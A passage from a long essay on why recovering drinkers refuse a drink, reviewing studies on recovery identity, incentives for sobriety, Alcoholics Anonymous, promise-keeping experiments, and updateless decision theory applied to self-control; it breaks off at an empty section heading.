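People who adopt the identity also tend to have had worse problems. In the British survey, 32% of those in recovery had ever been diagnosed with an alcohol or drug disorder, compared with 10% of those who had never been in recovery. Those in recovery were also more likely to have had treatment. The identity could help people with severe problems a great deal and still show no advantage in a survey, because those who adopt it started out worse off.

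Moderate drinkers outnumbered abstainers in Cunningham and colleagues' sample, but this may not count against the theories that explain why abstinence can hold where moderation fails. At their heaviest, the moderate drinkers had drunk about 29 drinks a week, compared with about 54 for the abstainers, and they had had fewer symptoms of dependence. Many of them may never have been as strongly tempted by a drink as the woman at the wedding is, so they would have had less need for a bright line. The survey also can't show how many people tried to drink moderately and failed, because it included only people who were doing well. The Recovery Research Institute's *Non-abstinent recovery approaches are common, though abstinence associated with better quality of life* reports that Americans who abstained completely were doing better on average than those who still used something, but abstaining may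 not be the reason, since people choose their own goals.

### Paying people to stay sober

If people refuse drinks because of the consequences, changing the consequences should change how much they drink. Contingency management is a treatment that changes the consequences directly. Patients regularly give a breath or urine sample, and if it shows no alcohol or drugs, they receive a voucher or a chance to win a prize.

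Nancy Petry and colleagues (2000) tested prizes for sobriety with 42 alcohol-dependent veterans. All had standard treatment for eight weeks, and half could also draw for prizes whenever they passed a breath test. By the end, 69% of those who could win prizes had stayed sober throughout, compared with 39% of the others. Michael McDonell and colleagues (2021) ran a larger trial with 158 American Indian and Alaska Native adults, using a urine test that detects alcohol for several days. Over twelve weeks, participants who earned rewards for abstaining gave alcohol-free samples 59% of the time, compared with 38% for those who received rewards whatever the result.

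Rewards also work better when they come quickly, which fits steep discounting. Jennifer Lussier and colleagues (2006) combined 30 studies of vouchers as a treatment for the use of various drugs, and found larger effects when patients received the voucher immediately and when it was worth more.

These results count against the idea that addicted people cannot help what they do, but they are less relevant to commitments that nothing enforces, because the researchers enforced these ones. The way the programmes schedule rewards is more informative. The reward usually grows with each clean sample and drops back to its starting value after a lapse, so a patient who drinks today loses part of what she could have earned over the following weeks. The programme thus creates the kind of stake that Ainslie thinks people create for themselves. John Roll, Stephen Higgins and Gary Badger (1996) compared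 this schedule with a flat rate in an experiment with 60 smokers, keeping the total available the same. Smokers abstained under both schedules, but those on the rising one were less likely to start again once they had stopped. People evidently respond when one lapse threatens a series of rewards, but the experiment does not show whether they set up such a series in their own minds.

Most of the benefit disappears after the payments end. Meredith Ginley and colleagues (2021) combined 23 trials that followed patients after treatment, typically for about six months. Patients who had received incentives still had 22% higher odds of testing drug-free than patients who had received other treatments. If 40 out of 100 patients tested clean after other treatments, about 45 would after incentives. Bénabou and Tirole would expect little benefit to remain, because people who abstain for money learn little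 about their willpower. They have more trouble explaining why any remains, since in their model outside control never makes a person more likely to try afterwards. The remaining benefit may come from weaker cravings after some months without the drug.

People will sometimes give up money for an incentive to stay sober. Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, found this in a three-week experiment with 229 male cycle rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India. The drivers came to an office each day and took a breath test. One group received 120 rupees if they were sober and 60 if they weren't. A control group received 90 either way. A third group could choose between the sobriety incentive and a fixed payment, whose size Schilbach varied.

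The incentive paid 120 rupees for a sober day and less otherwise. A driver who expected to be sober should therefore have chosen it over a fixed 90 rupees just for the money, but he could not earn more by choosing it over a fixed 120 or 150. About half of the drivers still chose it over 120 rupees, and about a third chose it over 150. Those who turned down 150 gave up at least 30 rupees a day, although they could have taken the fixed payment and not drunk.

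Unless they were trying to please the researchers, these drivers must have foreseen that they would otherwise drink more than they wanted to. Their choice is better evidence of self-prediction than anything in the surveys of identity. It also suggests that they didn't trust a personal rule to limit their drinking, or they would have made one and kept the money. Gul and Pesendorfer's model doesn't support the alternative explanation that the drivers chose the incentive because it makes a sober day less of a struggle. In that model, making a temptation more expensive without removing it only leaves a person worse off, and a penalty of 60 rupees doesn't remove the alcohol from sight.

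The incentives made the drivers drink less during the day, but they drank just as much overall, so they seem to have moved their drinking to the evening. A man who had come to see himself as sober would presumably have drunk less in the evening too. The drivers on incentives also saved 50% more, an increase too large to come only from spending less on alcohol. Being sober may have made them more patient about money. If so, a drink can affect later choices through its direct effect on the brain as well as through its effect on a person's confidence.

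### What happens after a lapse

In the 1980s the psychologists Alan Marlatt and Judith Gordon gave the name "abstinence violation effect" to a pattern in which, for example, a woman who has sworn off alcohol has one glass, concludes that she has failed, and finishes the bottle. In their account, she feels guilty because the glass conflicts with her view of herself as someone who abstains. She can put the lapse behind her if she blames it on a bad day, but if she blames a permanent weakness in herself, she stops believing that she can control her drinking and continues.

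Both explanations of the refusal predict this effect. Ainslie would say that the first glass damaged her confidence that she will stay sober later, and that this confidence was her main reason to refuse a second. Bénabou and Tirole would add that she has learned something about her willpower. On the identity explanation, she refused because drinking conflicted with who she was, and after the first glass she is no longer sure that it does. Marlatt and Gordon's description includes both a threatened self-image and a loss of confidence, so showing that the effect exists won't decide between the two explanations. It might help to know which part of a person's reaction leads to the next drink.

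Early studies asked people to explain past slips. Curry, Marlatt and Gordon (1987) found that smokers who relapsed fully after a slip were more likely to blame the slip on lasting faults in themselves than smokers who slipped and recovered. But the full relapse may itself have led smokers to explain their first cigarette that way.

Saul Shiffman and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people who were quitting smoking small computers on which to record each lapse as it happened. In a 1996 study of 133 smokers who had lapsed, guilt and self-blame after the first cigarette did little to predict how soon they would smoke again. In a 2000 study, Shiffman's group asked participants about their confidence every day. Confidence stayed high and steady while people abstained, then dropped and began to fluctuate after the first lapse. People who had lapsed were more likely to relapse fully after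 a day of low confidence, even allowing for how much they had already smoked.

Together these results favour a version of the bargain, because people's expectations of themselves predicted relapse better than how bad they felt about what they had done. But low confidence may partly reflect a strong craving that would have led to relapse anyway. Shiffman's group also didn't ask people whether they still thought of themselves as non-smokers, so a change of identity could have caused the loss of confidence.

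With alcohol, feeling bad may matter more. Mark Muraven and colleagues (2005) had 106 social drinkers carry similar computers. Those who were more upset about having exceeded their own limit the night before went on to drink more. *Study shows violating intentions related to drinking predicts future alcohol problems* (Arizona State University, 2022) reports that among young adults, drinking more than they had planned predicted later problems better than the amount they drank did. Broken intentions might cause such problems by discouraging people, but poor control over drinking would lead to both even if neither caused the other.

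An identity can be designed to survive a lapse. Frings, Wood and colleagues (2019) propose that a recovery identity protects people partly by giving events a less damaging meaning. A woman who expects setbacks in recovery can treat a glass of wine as one of them and pour away the rest of the bottle. But she then also has less to lose by drinking that glass. Ainslie described the same trade-off when comparing a strict dieter with someone who is "just trying to cut down".

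### "I am an alcoholic" and "one day at a time"

Members of Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) have their own way of talking about identity, and there is evidence that AA helps people stop drinking. *Alcoholics Anonymous and other 12-step programs for alcohol use disorder* (Kelly, Humphreys and Ferri, 2020), a review for the medical research organisation Cochrane, covered 27 studies with 10,565 participants. In the most rigorous trials, therapists followed a manual for encouraging patients to join AA. About 42% of those patients were completely abstinent a year later, compared with about 35% of patients given other treatments, such as cognitive behavioural therapy. Saitz, in *Are Alcoholics Anonymous and Other 12-step Programs Effective for Alcohol Use Disorder?*, objects that these trials tested the therapy and not AA itself. That is true, but the purpose of the therapy was to get people to attend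 AA.

To learn how AA helps, John Kelly, Bettina Hoeppner and colleagues (2012) analysed data on 1,726 people from a large American treatment trial. They compared people's AA attendance in the first three months with changes in their lives at nine months and their drinking at fifteen. People who attended more drank less later, mostly because they had more friends who supported their sobriety and fewer who drank, and because they had become more confident of staying sober in social situations. Among those who had come from inpatient treatment, greater spirituality also played a part. The researchers did not measure identity, so they could not say whether it contributed. Confidence again mattered, this time in social situations like the one the woman faces at the wedding.

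Support groups matter less as recovery goes on. Turning Point's *Peer support involvement linked to lower relapse risk in early recovery* (2026) describes a study of 367 people over one year. Among those in their first year of recovery, 63% of people with little involvement in a support group relapsed, compared with 23% of those who were highly involved. After more than five years in recovery, involvement made no significant difference. This suggests that by then, whatever keeps people sober does not depend on the group. *'I'm getting the balls to say no'* (Webb, Clayson and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar change among people interviewed over four years, most of whom went from relying on a group to making their own decisions.

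Members of AA introduce themselves at meetings with "I am an alcoholic", even after decades without a drink. The American Society of Addiction Medicine (2025) describes AA's underlying philosophy as holding that addiction is incurable and people are powerless over the substance, so controlled use is not possible. Someone who says "I am an alcoholic" in this sense is predicting that if she has one drink, she won't be able to stop. This seems to explain the habit better than the idea that identity simply makes people act like the kind of person they think they are. Alcoholics are known for drinking, so on that account the phrase would encourage members to drink.

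Such a belief is very useful in Ainslie's bargain. A woman who is confident of staying sober, but thinks one drink always leads to relapse, has reason to refuse even when only four evenings are at stake. She also won't take six good years as a sign that she can now drink safely. On the identity explanation, the phrase reminds her which rules apply to her, and she needn't think about what would happen if she drank. An AA member who says it may mean it either way, or both.

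The belief can make things worse if she does drink. William Miller and colleagues (1996) followed 122 people after they entered treatment for alcohol problems. Of the many possible predictors of relapse they tested, a lack of ways to cope and a belief that alcoholism is a disease stood out. Someone who believes she is powerless after the first drink has little reason to resist the second. But people with more severe problems may also find the disease view more convincing, which would produce the same result.

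AA's advice to take sobriety "one day at a time" is harder for Ainslie to explain. Members are supposed to think only about staying sober today, but in his account a woman who really considered only tonight would drink the wine. One could answer that AA also has members treat each day as part of a series. They count their sober days, receive medallions for a month or a year, and customarily restart the count from zero if they drink, much like a patient whose vouchers go back to their starting value.

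The slogan "one day at a time" may instead be meant to help newcomers who lack confidence. A newcomer who imagines never drinking again may well doubt that she can do it, and in Ainslie's account someone without confidence has no reason to start. But she can be fairly sure of staying sober until bedtime. Holton's theory suits the slogan better, since a person who has decided only about today has no need to reconsider the next thirty years. The slogan fits less easily with a settled sober identity, because someone who takes herself to be a non-drinker has no reason to decide again each morning not to drink.

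### When identity keeps someone using

The philosopher Hanna Pickard argues in *Addiction and the Self* (2021) that identity can also explain why people keep taking drugs even when the drugs are ruining their lives. For some people, being an addict provides a sense of self and a place among others. If they have nothing to replace it with, recovery is an existential threat. They also know that others expect addicts to keep using whatever the consequences. Pickard thinks there is a simple explanation for why they do, which is that they see themselves as addicts and this is what addicts are supposed to do.

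This reverses the argument about the recovering alcoholic, since here sobriety would bring on the existential crisis. McConnell's "hopeless addict" is in a similar position, though McConnell stresses which futures make sense to the addict, while Pickard stresses how much he values the identity. Because she counts the identity among the things people value in drugs, her account is closest to the payoff version of identity, and an economist could fairly easily include it in an expected utility calculation.

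Pickard's addict and the AA member describe themselves in nearly the same words, but the addict uses and the AA member abstains. They attach different rules to the same category, or in Akerlof and Kranton's terms, they share a category *c* but have different prescriptions *P*. So to predict what someone will do from her identity, we have to know which rule she has learned and from whom. Pickard believes that people can leave the addict identity behind partly by imagining a new one and acting it out, but that this takes social and material resources many of them lack. Lindgren and colleagues' students only imagined a new identity.

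Owen Flanagan, a philosopher who was addicted to alcohol and sedatives for many years, doubts that any single account will cover every case. His book *What Is It Like to Be an Addict?* (2025) draws on science, memoirs and his own experience, and treats addiction as a varied group of conditions with psychological, biological and social causes. If he is right, researchers who look for one reason why alcoholics refuse a drink may be grouping together people who refuse for different reasons.

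Flanagan had argued in *The Shame of Addiction* (2013) that an addict fails twice by her own standards. She can't control her use, and she isn't living the life she thinks she should. She is ashamed of both, and he regards this shame as appropriate and often as a motive to recover. Marlatt and Gordon saw the same sort of feeling as a step towards relapse. Both views can be right if the effect of shame depends on whether the person thinks she can stop. A woman who is ashamed of last night's drinking has a reason to try if she thinks she can succeed, but otherwise she may drink to get rid of the feeling.

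## Evidence from laboratory and field experiments

Experimenters can also study commitments that do not involve alcohol. They let volunteers make a plan or a promise, give them a reason to break it, and leave them free to do so. The stakes are usually a few pounds or euros and the commitment lasts minutes rather than years, but experimenters can change one possible motive at a time.

### Plans that people can drop halfway

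The woman at the wedding reverses her preference because the wine gets closer, but preferences can also reverse because a risk has passed. Many people prefer £30 for certain to an 80% chance of £50, but prefer a 20% chance of £50 to a 25% chance of £30. An expected utility maximiser couldn't have both preferences, because dividing both chances by four doesn't change which option has the higher expected utility.

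Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, turned this into a problem with the same structure as the wedding. The student can exit, which gives her a 25% chance of £31 and otherwise £1. If she goes on instead, she has a 25% chance of reaching a choice between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £50, and otherwise gets nothing. Suppose that at the start she most prefers to go on and then gamble, which gives her a 20% chance of £50, but that at the later choice she would rather have the certain £30. A naive student goes on and takes the £30, although the exit would have given her £1 more whether or not she was lucky. A sophisticated student foresees this and takes the exit. A resolute student goes on and gambles as planned.

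Fifty students at the University of York faced twelve problems of this kind and bid for the right to play each one. Hey and Lotito inferred each student's type from her choices and bids rather than asking what she planned to do. A student who isn't bound by her plan has no incentive to report it honestly, and being asked might make her think she ought to have one. Binding her to her answer would have turned the problem into one of precommitment. The naive type fitted 25 students best, the resolute 20 and the sophisticated 5. Among the 28 students whose preferences clearly departed from expected utility, the numbers were 15, 12 and 1.

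Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used a simpler task with 71 participants in Rome. Each participant divided €40 between left and right. Chance picked a side, and the participant divided the money on that side between left and right again, before chance picked once more. They did this 27 times with different known probabilities, and the experimenters paid them for one problem drawn at random. The design added a myopic type, who treats each choice as if it were the last. In one of the problems, the chance of left is 60% at first and 80% after that. Four people with the same attitude to risk, who all give too much weight to small chances, would then act as follows:

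| Type | Money placed on left at first | Money placed on left again if chance picks left |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | €28.88 | €23.32 |
| Naive | €28.88 | €19.93 |
| Sophisticated | €24.69 | €17.04 |
| Myopic | €20.00 | €13.80 |

Of the 71 participants, the resolute type fitted 39 best (55%), the sophisticated type 16 (23%), the naive type 9 (13%) and the myopic type 7 (10%). But for 35 participants, no type fitted significantly better than all the others. Among the remaining 36, the resolute type fitted 61% best.

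These classifications assume that each person stays the same type throughout, makes random errors of a particular form, and weighs chances according to a particular formula. A person also counts as resolute whenever her later choices match what looked best at the start, so someone who worked out the whole problem once and didn't work it out again would count as resolute without having resisted any temptation. Hey and Lotito suspected that their students used the 15 minutes they had for each set of problems to settle on a strategy. The temptation to depart from it was also slight, since the naive person in the table abandons her plan to move just €3.39 from one side to the other.

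Later experiments with unknown probabilities gave very different results. In *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Georgalos, 2020), 58 people bet on the colour of a ball drawn from a transparent machine that kept the balls moving, so they could only guess how many there were of each colour. After dividing their money between three colours, they learned that one colour had been ruled out and could divide the remaining money again. By the stricter of two statistical criteria, 48% were expected utility maximisers, 31% sophisticated, 16% naive and only 5% resolute.

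In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues reused the left-and-right task but hid the probabilities. They classified 36% of 58 paid participants as resolute, compared with 24% of 58 unpaid ones, and hardly anyone as sophisticated. These shares are doubtful. Expected utility is a special case of the preferences they assumed, so the resolute model should fit an expected utility maximiser almost as well as the expected utility model does. Yet the resolute model ranked last of the four models for more than half of the participants, often by a wide margin, which suggests that the estimation didn't always find the best fit.

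Some people seem to carry out plans that they would no longer choose afresh, but estimates of the share of these resolute people range from 5% to 55%, depending heavily on the task and the statistical model. The experiments don't show why people do this, since a habit of consistency, a self-image as a consistent person and inertia would all produce the same choices.

### Promises to other people

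A promise gives people a clearer reason to do what they said they would. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) studied promises in a game with two players, who can be thought of as an investor and a worker. If the investor stays out, each gets $5. If she joins and the worker shirks, he gets $14 and she gets nothing. If he makes an effort, he gets $10 and she has a five-in-six chance of getting $12, and otherwise gets nothing. An investor who ends up with nothing can't tell whether the worker shirked or was unlucky. When workers could send the investor a written message beforehand, the share who made an effort rose from 44% to 67%. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports nearly identical behaviour when the experimenters couldn't see who had chosen what, so the workers weren't just trying to impress the experimenters.

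Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt. They assume that a worker feels guilty in proportion to how much he thinks he is letting the investor down. If τ is the probability that, in his opinion, she assigns to his making an effort, and γ is how sensitive he is to guilt, he makes the effort when

14 − 10γτ < 10

The 10 that is multiplied by γτ is the investor's average payoff when the worker makes an effort. A worker with a γ of 0.5 makes the effort only if he thinks she is more than 80% sure that he will (τ above 80%). If his promise raises τ from 60% to 90%, it changes his choice, even though he doesn't care about keeping promises as such.

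Another possibility is that people want to keep their word. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) separates this motive from concern about what the other person expects. In each of eight rounds, 192 students in Jena, Germany, chatted in pairs before chance decided which of the two would choose between the shirking and effort payoffs, now in euros. Most promised to be generous. The experimenter then swapped half of the recipients. The choosers knew about the swap and could read what their new recipient had been promised, but the recipients didn't know. A swapped recipient who had been promised generosity therefore still expected it just as much, and the choosers understood this. If the choosers cared only about expectations, they should have honoured a promise made by someone else as often as their own.

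They didn't, but Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa got the opposite result in *Promises and Partner-Switch* (2021), which applied the same swap to the original investor game with 226 students in Rome. The table gives the share of people who acted generously after making a promise.

| Whom they were paired with | Vanberg | Di Bartolomeo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The person they had promised | 73% | 74% |
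| A person someone else had promised | 54% | 70% |
| A person who had received no promise | 52% | 59% |

In Jena, people kept their own promises but ignored other people's. In Rome, they honoured both about equally often, and were significantly less generous to someone who had no promise to rely on. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that the chat in Jena produced agreements, because either person might end up choosing and each could say "I will if you will". In Rome, only the worker could send a message. People may feel bound by an agreement in a way they don't by a one-sided promise. The students also came from different countries, so culture could explain some of the difference.

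Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer (2017) varied expectations directly with a random device that sometimes made a promise impossible to keep. People were more generous when the recipient had more reason to expect generosity. Ederer and Stremitzer proposed that people feel guilty about disappointing expectations only if they raised those expectations themselves. This would explain the results from Jena, but not why the students in Rome honoured strangers' promises.

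Making a promise may also matter less than being the sort of person who makes one. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters (2016) distinguished a wish to be consistent with oneself from an obligation to whoever received the promise. According to Di Bartolomeo and colleagues' summary, they concluded that trustworthy people are more likely to promise, but that promising doesn't make people trustworthy. In the Rome experiment, workers who hadn't promised made an effort only 29% to 39% of the time, whomever they were paired with. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) replaced free messages with a ready-made promise that workers could choose whether to send, and behaviour was much the same as with no messages.

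These experiments show that people keep commitments to strangers who will never find out whether they did. This is hard to explain as a bargain with their later selves, because they never met the same stranger twice and breaking a promise would have had little effect on them afterwards. A resolution to stay sober differs from these promises, though, because the woman at the wedding can release herself from it, while only the other person can release a promiser. A promiser can also disappoint the other person's expectations, but if the woman disappoints anyone, it is a later self who will remember having wanted the wine. People in the promise experiments also faced no craving, and their preferences had no time to reverse. Of the motives for keeping a promise, the wish to be consistent with oneself would apply most directly to sobriety, but these experiments support it least.

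### Words that mention an identity

If identity affects behaviour, reminding people of an identity might change what they do. Christopher Bryan and colleagues (2011) tested this with registered voters, who answered a short online survey the day before or the morning of an election. The survey asked half of them how important it was "to vote" and the other half how important it was "to be a voter". In an experiment with 214 participants during a 2009 New Jersey election, 90% of those who read about being a voter turned out, compared with 79% of the others. An earlier experiment in California found a gap of about 14 points, and both effects would be very large for a change to one phrase.

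Alan Gerber and colleagues (2016) repeated the comparison by telephone with several thousand voters before primary elections in 2014. The difference in turnout was approximately zero, and a much shorter ordinary reminder to vote worked better than either wording. Bryan's team replied that few people cared about those primaries, so identifying as a voter in them had little appeal. Gerber's team then ran a replication in more prominent elections and again found no effect. Bryan and colleagues (2019) reanalysed those data and argued that the replicators' design and analysis choices had hidden a real effect. Gerber's team designed a further replication to meet the objections and still found no effect. The wording may still work under narrow conditions, but it is unlikely to raise turnout by ten points.

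Bryan's team (2013) also compared the words "cheater" and "cheating". They asked students to think of a number from one to ten and paid them $5 if they said it was even. When people have no reason to lie, only about a fifth think of an even number. Half of the students told that the research was about "cheating" reported an even number, compared with 21% of those told it was about "cheaters". The experiment was small, and the voting dispute is a reason to want much larger ones. Identity wording can also backfire. Emily Foster-Hanson and colleagues (2020) found that young children asked to "be helpers" helped less after a setback than those asked "to help". This could also happen to a woman who thinks of herself as sober and then has a drink.

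Vanessa Patrick and Henrik Hagtvedt (2012) told 120 students who wanted to eat more healthily to respond to temptation with either "I don't" or "I can't". On the way out, each student could take a chocolate bar or a granola bar. Of those who had practised "I don't", 64% chose the granola bar, compared with 39% of those who had practised "I can't". In a second study, 30 women used a phrase for ten days to keep up a health goal. Eight of the ten who used "I don't" persisted to the end, compared with one of the ten who used "I can't" and three of the ten whom the researchers just told to say no.

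Patrick and Hagtvedt think "I don't" works because it sounds like a person's own decision, whereas "I can't" suggests that someone else has forbidden it. The second study had ten women in each group, so it is very weak evidence. As the discussion of volitional necessity showed, "I can't drink" may also express what a recovering alcoholic most cares about. The experimenters chose the phrases, as with the ready-made promises that had little effect, whereas a woman who has said "I don't drink" for six years chose her own words, perhaps because she had already stopped.

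### Acting to get good news

In Quattrone and Tversky's cold-water experiment, published in 1984, 27 of the 38 students kept their hands in the water for longer or shorter than before, whichever suggested a healthy heart. The nine who admitted trying to change their times were much less likely than the others to conclude that their hearts were healthy.

Quattrone and Tversky also asked students to imagine supporting a party in a country with millions of voters. Some read that voters with no party would decide the election, and others that it would depend on which party's supporters turned out in greater numbers. One vote makes equally little difference in both cases, but students were more willing to vote when they read that supporters' turnout would decide the election. They seem to have reasoned that if they voted, people like them would too. The woman at the wedding reasons the same way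 if she takes tonight's refusal as a sign of what her later selves will do. However, the students only imagined voting and didn't have to give anything up to do it.

Steven Sloman and colleagues (2010) found that this kind of self-deception depends on how precise the feedback is. They asked participants to do a computer task as fast as they could, and told them that speed was a sign of either high or low intelligence. Participants adjusted their speed to get the flattering result when feedback on their performance was vague, but not when it gave exact figures. A woman who never drinks gets exact feedback, since she either drank or she didn't. If the result extends to alcohol, she is less able to deceive herself than someone who is trying to "drink sensibly".

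### Telling a limit from a price

None of these experiments separates identity as a limit on choice from identity as a payoff, because each offered people roughly one size of reward for breaking a commitment. About a quarter of the promisers in Jena broke their word to the person they had given it to and gained €4, so they evidently had no such limit. The rest may have had one, or they may have wanted more than €4. The cold-water experiment comes closest to supporting a particular version of identity as a payoff, since good news about one's heart is the kind of belief that people might make sacrifices to protect. But it concerned health rather than character, and the students had no commitment to keep.

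Gregory Berns and colleagues (2012) scanned people's brains as they chose between opposite statements about themselves, some trivial, such as preferring tea or coffee, and others about God or killing. Afterwards, participants could name a sum between $1 and $100 for which they would sign a document stating the opposite of what they had chosen, or they could refuse to sell. The statements they refused to sell had produced more activity in brain areas that other studies link to retrieving rules. This fits the idea that people rule some options out instead of weighing them against money. But those areas have other functions too, and $100 is a small sum for denying one's faith, so some who refused might have accepted more.

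A better experiment would use an existing commitment that people can break without much danger. The participants could be long-term vegetarians who are willing to consider eating a mouthful of chicken. Each would say yes or no to a list of payments from £1 to £10,000, knowing that the experimenters might carry out one of the answers. Half would learn that they would get the same offer every month for a year, and the other half that they would get it only once. If people refuse mainly because of the precedent, those who expect more offers should refuse more often. Before seeing the list, everyone could pay £5 to leave. People who fear finding out that they would eat meat for money have a reason to pay, but people who have already ruled it out don't, unless they find the offers insulting.

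A vegetarian who refused £10,000 to eat chicken might still accept a larger sum, so the experimenters should also ask whether she would eat it if they gave £200 to a charity that treats sick children, and whether she would give £200 of her own to that charity. Suppose she refuses the £10,000, eats the chicken for the donation, and wouldn't donate £200 of her own. If breaking her commitment reduced her self-image by a fixed amount, avoiding that loss would have to be worth both more than £10,000 and less than £200 to her, which is impossible. A defender of the payoff version could reply that eating meat to help a child damages her self-image less than eating it for money, but he would then have to say in advance which reasons reduce the damage.

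## Updateless decision procedures and human self-control

Some people in laboratory experiments carry out plans they would no longer choose if they were starting over. Updateless decision theory makes this a rule for an ideal agent, which does whatever looked best before it learned what it now knows. Wei Dai proposed the theory on the online forum LessWrong with artificial intelligence in mind, but people there have also used similar ideas to lose weight and keep up habits. The theory seems to fit a woman who refuses wine at a wedding because, a week earlier, she had wanted to stay sober there.

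### Choosing a policy in advance

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009, Dai asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm receives an input X, which contains all its memories and observations, and has to return an output Y. It also has a list of programs, each representing a way the world might work, and a utility function over the ways those programs could run. For each possible output, it estimates what would happen in all the programs if it returned that output whenever it received X. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility. It never uses X to change the probabilities it assigns to the programs.

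Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. You see heads. Paying now gets you nothing, so an agent that considers only what can still happen will refuse. Dai's algorithm still gives tails half the weight. If you start with $100 and the predictor is never wrong, being someone who pays leaves you with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while being someone who refuses leaves you with $100 however the coin lands.

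An updateless agent still responds to what it sees. In another of Dai's examples, an AI predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. It scores best on average if its probability for red always equals the share of remaining balls that are red, so after one red ball it puts the chance of another at 4/9. An ordinary agent that updates its beliefs would give the same answer. The two differ only when what an agent would do in one situation affects what happens to it in another.

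Dai later found a flaw in this procedure. Suppose someone copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy has to choose A or B without talking to the other, and each gets $10 if they choose differently. If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will make the same choice it does, both options appear to earn nothing. If it assumes that copy 2 will make the opposite choice, both options appear to earn $10, so it may as well choose A. But copy 2 can reason the same way and also choose A.

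In version 1.1 of the theory, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, meaning an output for every input it might receive. The best policies here are "A if I am 1, B if I am 2" and the reverse. Both copies break the tie in the same way, and each then does its part. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the two versions formally:

Version 1.0: on receiving X, return the Y with the highest Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

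Version 1.1: find the policy f with the highest Σ M(f, E) × U(E), then return f(X)

E is one way all the programs might run, and U(E) is its utility. M is the probability of E if the agent returns Y on receiving X, or, in version 1.1, if it follows the policy f. Version 1.1 can easily handle a rule with exceptions, such as "champagne on New Year's Eve and nothing otherwise", because it compares complete rules.

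### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case in which keeping to an earlier policy can save your life. A traveller is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take him to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make him pay once they arrive, but she is very good at telling whether people are lying. Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Parfit's Hitchhiker* that this driver has an ordinary reason for what she does, unlike the strange predictors in similar puzzles.

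Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put the value of rescue at $1,000,000 and the driver's accuracy at 99%. If dying in the desert counts as zero, the two policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Chance of rescue | Value if rescued | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on arrival | 99% | 999,000 | 989,010 |
| Refuse on arrival | 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

Paying is still the better policy even if the driver is right only slightly more than half the time. But once the traveller reaches the city, he can have 999,000 by paying or 1,000,000 by walking away. Under causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by its effects, he should walk away because paying can't affect a rescue that has already happened. Under evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it is evidence for, he should also walk away because he already knows he is safe. A traveller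 who follows either theory can foresee in the desert that he won't pay, so he can't honestly say that he will, and the driver leaves him there.

An updateless traveller works out that the best policy includes paying on arrival, and reaching the city doesn't change that calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose functional decision theory gives the same answer, argue that it is rational for him to pay. He would gladly have bound himself to pay if he could, and they think that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is rational to behave as if you had. Unlike McClennen's resolute chooser, who keeps to a plan she has actually made, the updateless traveller pays even if he never made a plan, because he would have wanted to make one.

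Many philosophers disagree. In his critique *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. You can see a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other, and the predictor put the million there only if she expected you to leave the thousand behind. Schwarz calls taking both boxes the rational choice, since it is certain to make you $1,000 richer, though he grants that people who take one box nearly always leave with more.

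DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, objects that an agent before learning something and the same agent afterwards are two decision-makers. Imagine that the traveller's mother, who values his life as much as he does, meets him and the driver in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, however glad she is that her son is alive. In DiGiovanni's view, the traveller in the city has no more reason to pay than his mother has to burn the $5. His earlier self might have been able to force him to pay, but that self's intention alone doesn't oblige him to.

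### Changed information and changed preferences

Like the traveller, the woman at the wedding does what looks best from an earlier standpoint and gives something up by doing it. He loses $1,000, and she takes 50 when she could have had 60. Both would have bound themselves beforehand if that had required only a small sacrifice.

However, they change their minds for different reasons. The traveller wants the same things in the city as he did in the desert, but now knows that he is safe. If he forgot that, he would want to be someone who pays. The woman has learned nothing important since last week, but she now values wine and sobriety differently. If she forgot that the waiter had arrived but kept her present values, she would still choose the wine. Ignoring new information therefore restores the traveller's earlier choice but not hers. The traveller also pays for a benefit he already has,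 whereas most of the benefit of refusing the wine is still to come.

Neither of McAllister's formulas allows for a change like hers, because the utility function U is the same whatever the input. An agent with a fixed U would value a sober Saturday the same on Monday as on Saturday evening, so it would never face her problem. *Updateless Decision Theory*, the LessWrong wiki page, begins with hyperbolic discounting as an example of the inconsistency that the theory is meant to address. But the theory, as the wiki describes it, only removes observations from the calculation. The page mentions exponential discounting as a cure for hyperbolic discounting, but that would change the agent's preferences rather than how it handles information.

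If U changes with the woman's mood, version 1.1 can make things worse. At the tray, the policy she values most over the four evenings is still one last binge, so version 1.1 selects it. The next evening her preferences have moved forward by a day, so it selects one last binge again. She drinks every night, each time following the policy she values most that evening. If she instead keeps the preferences she had five days before the wedding, version 1.1 selects sobriety on all four evenings.

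Going back to earlier beliefs can still help her if, five days ahead, she predicts whether she would drink at the wedding and stays at home if she expects that she would. Her earlier self then plays the part of the driver. By her standards when the tray is in front of her, the evening is worth 60 if she goes and drinks, 50 if she goes and refuses, and 38 if she stays at home. If her predictions are right 99% of the time, a policy of refusing is worth 49.9 on average and a policy of drinking 38.2, so refusing is better even by the standards of someone who craves the wine. This holds as long as she predicts correctly more than about 65% of the time. But if she is the bride's sister and has to attend whatever she predicts, she no longer has this reason to refuse.

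### Returning to earlier preferences

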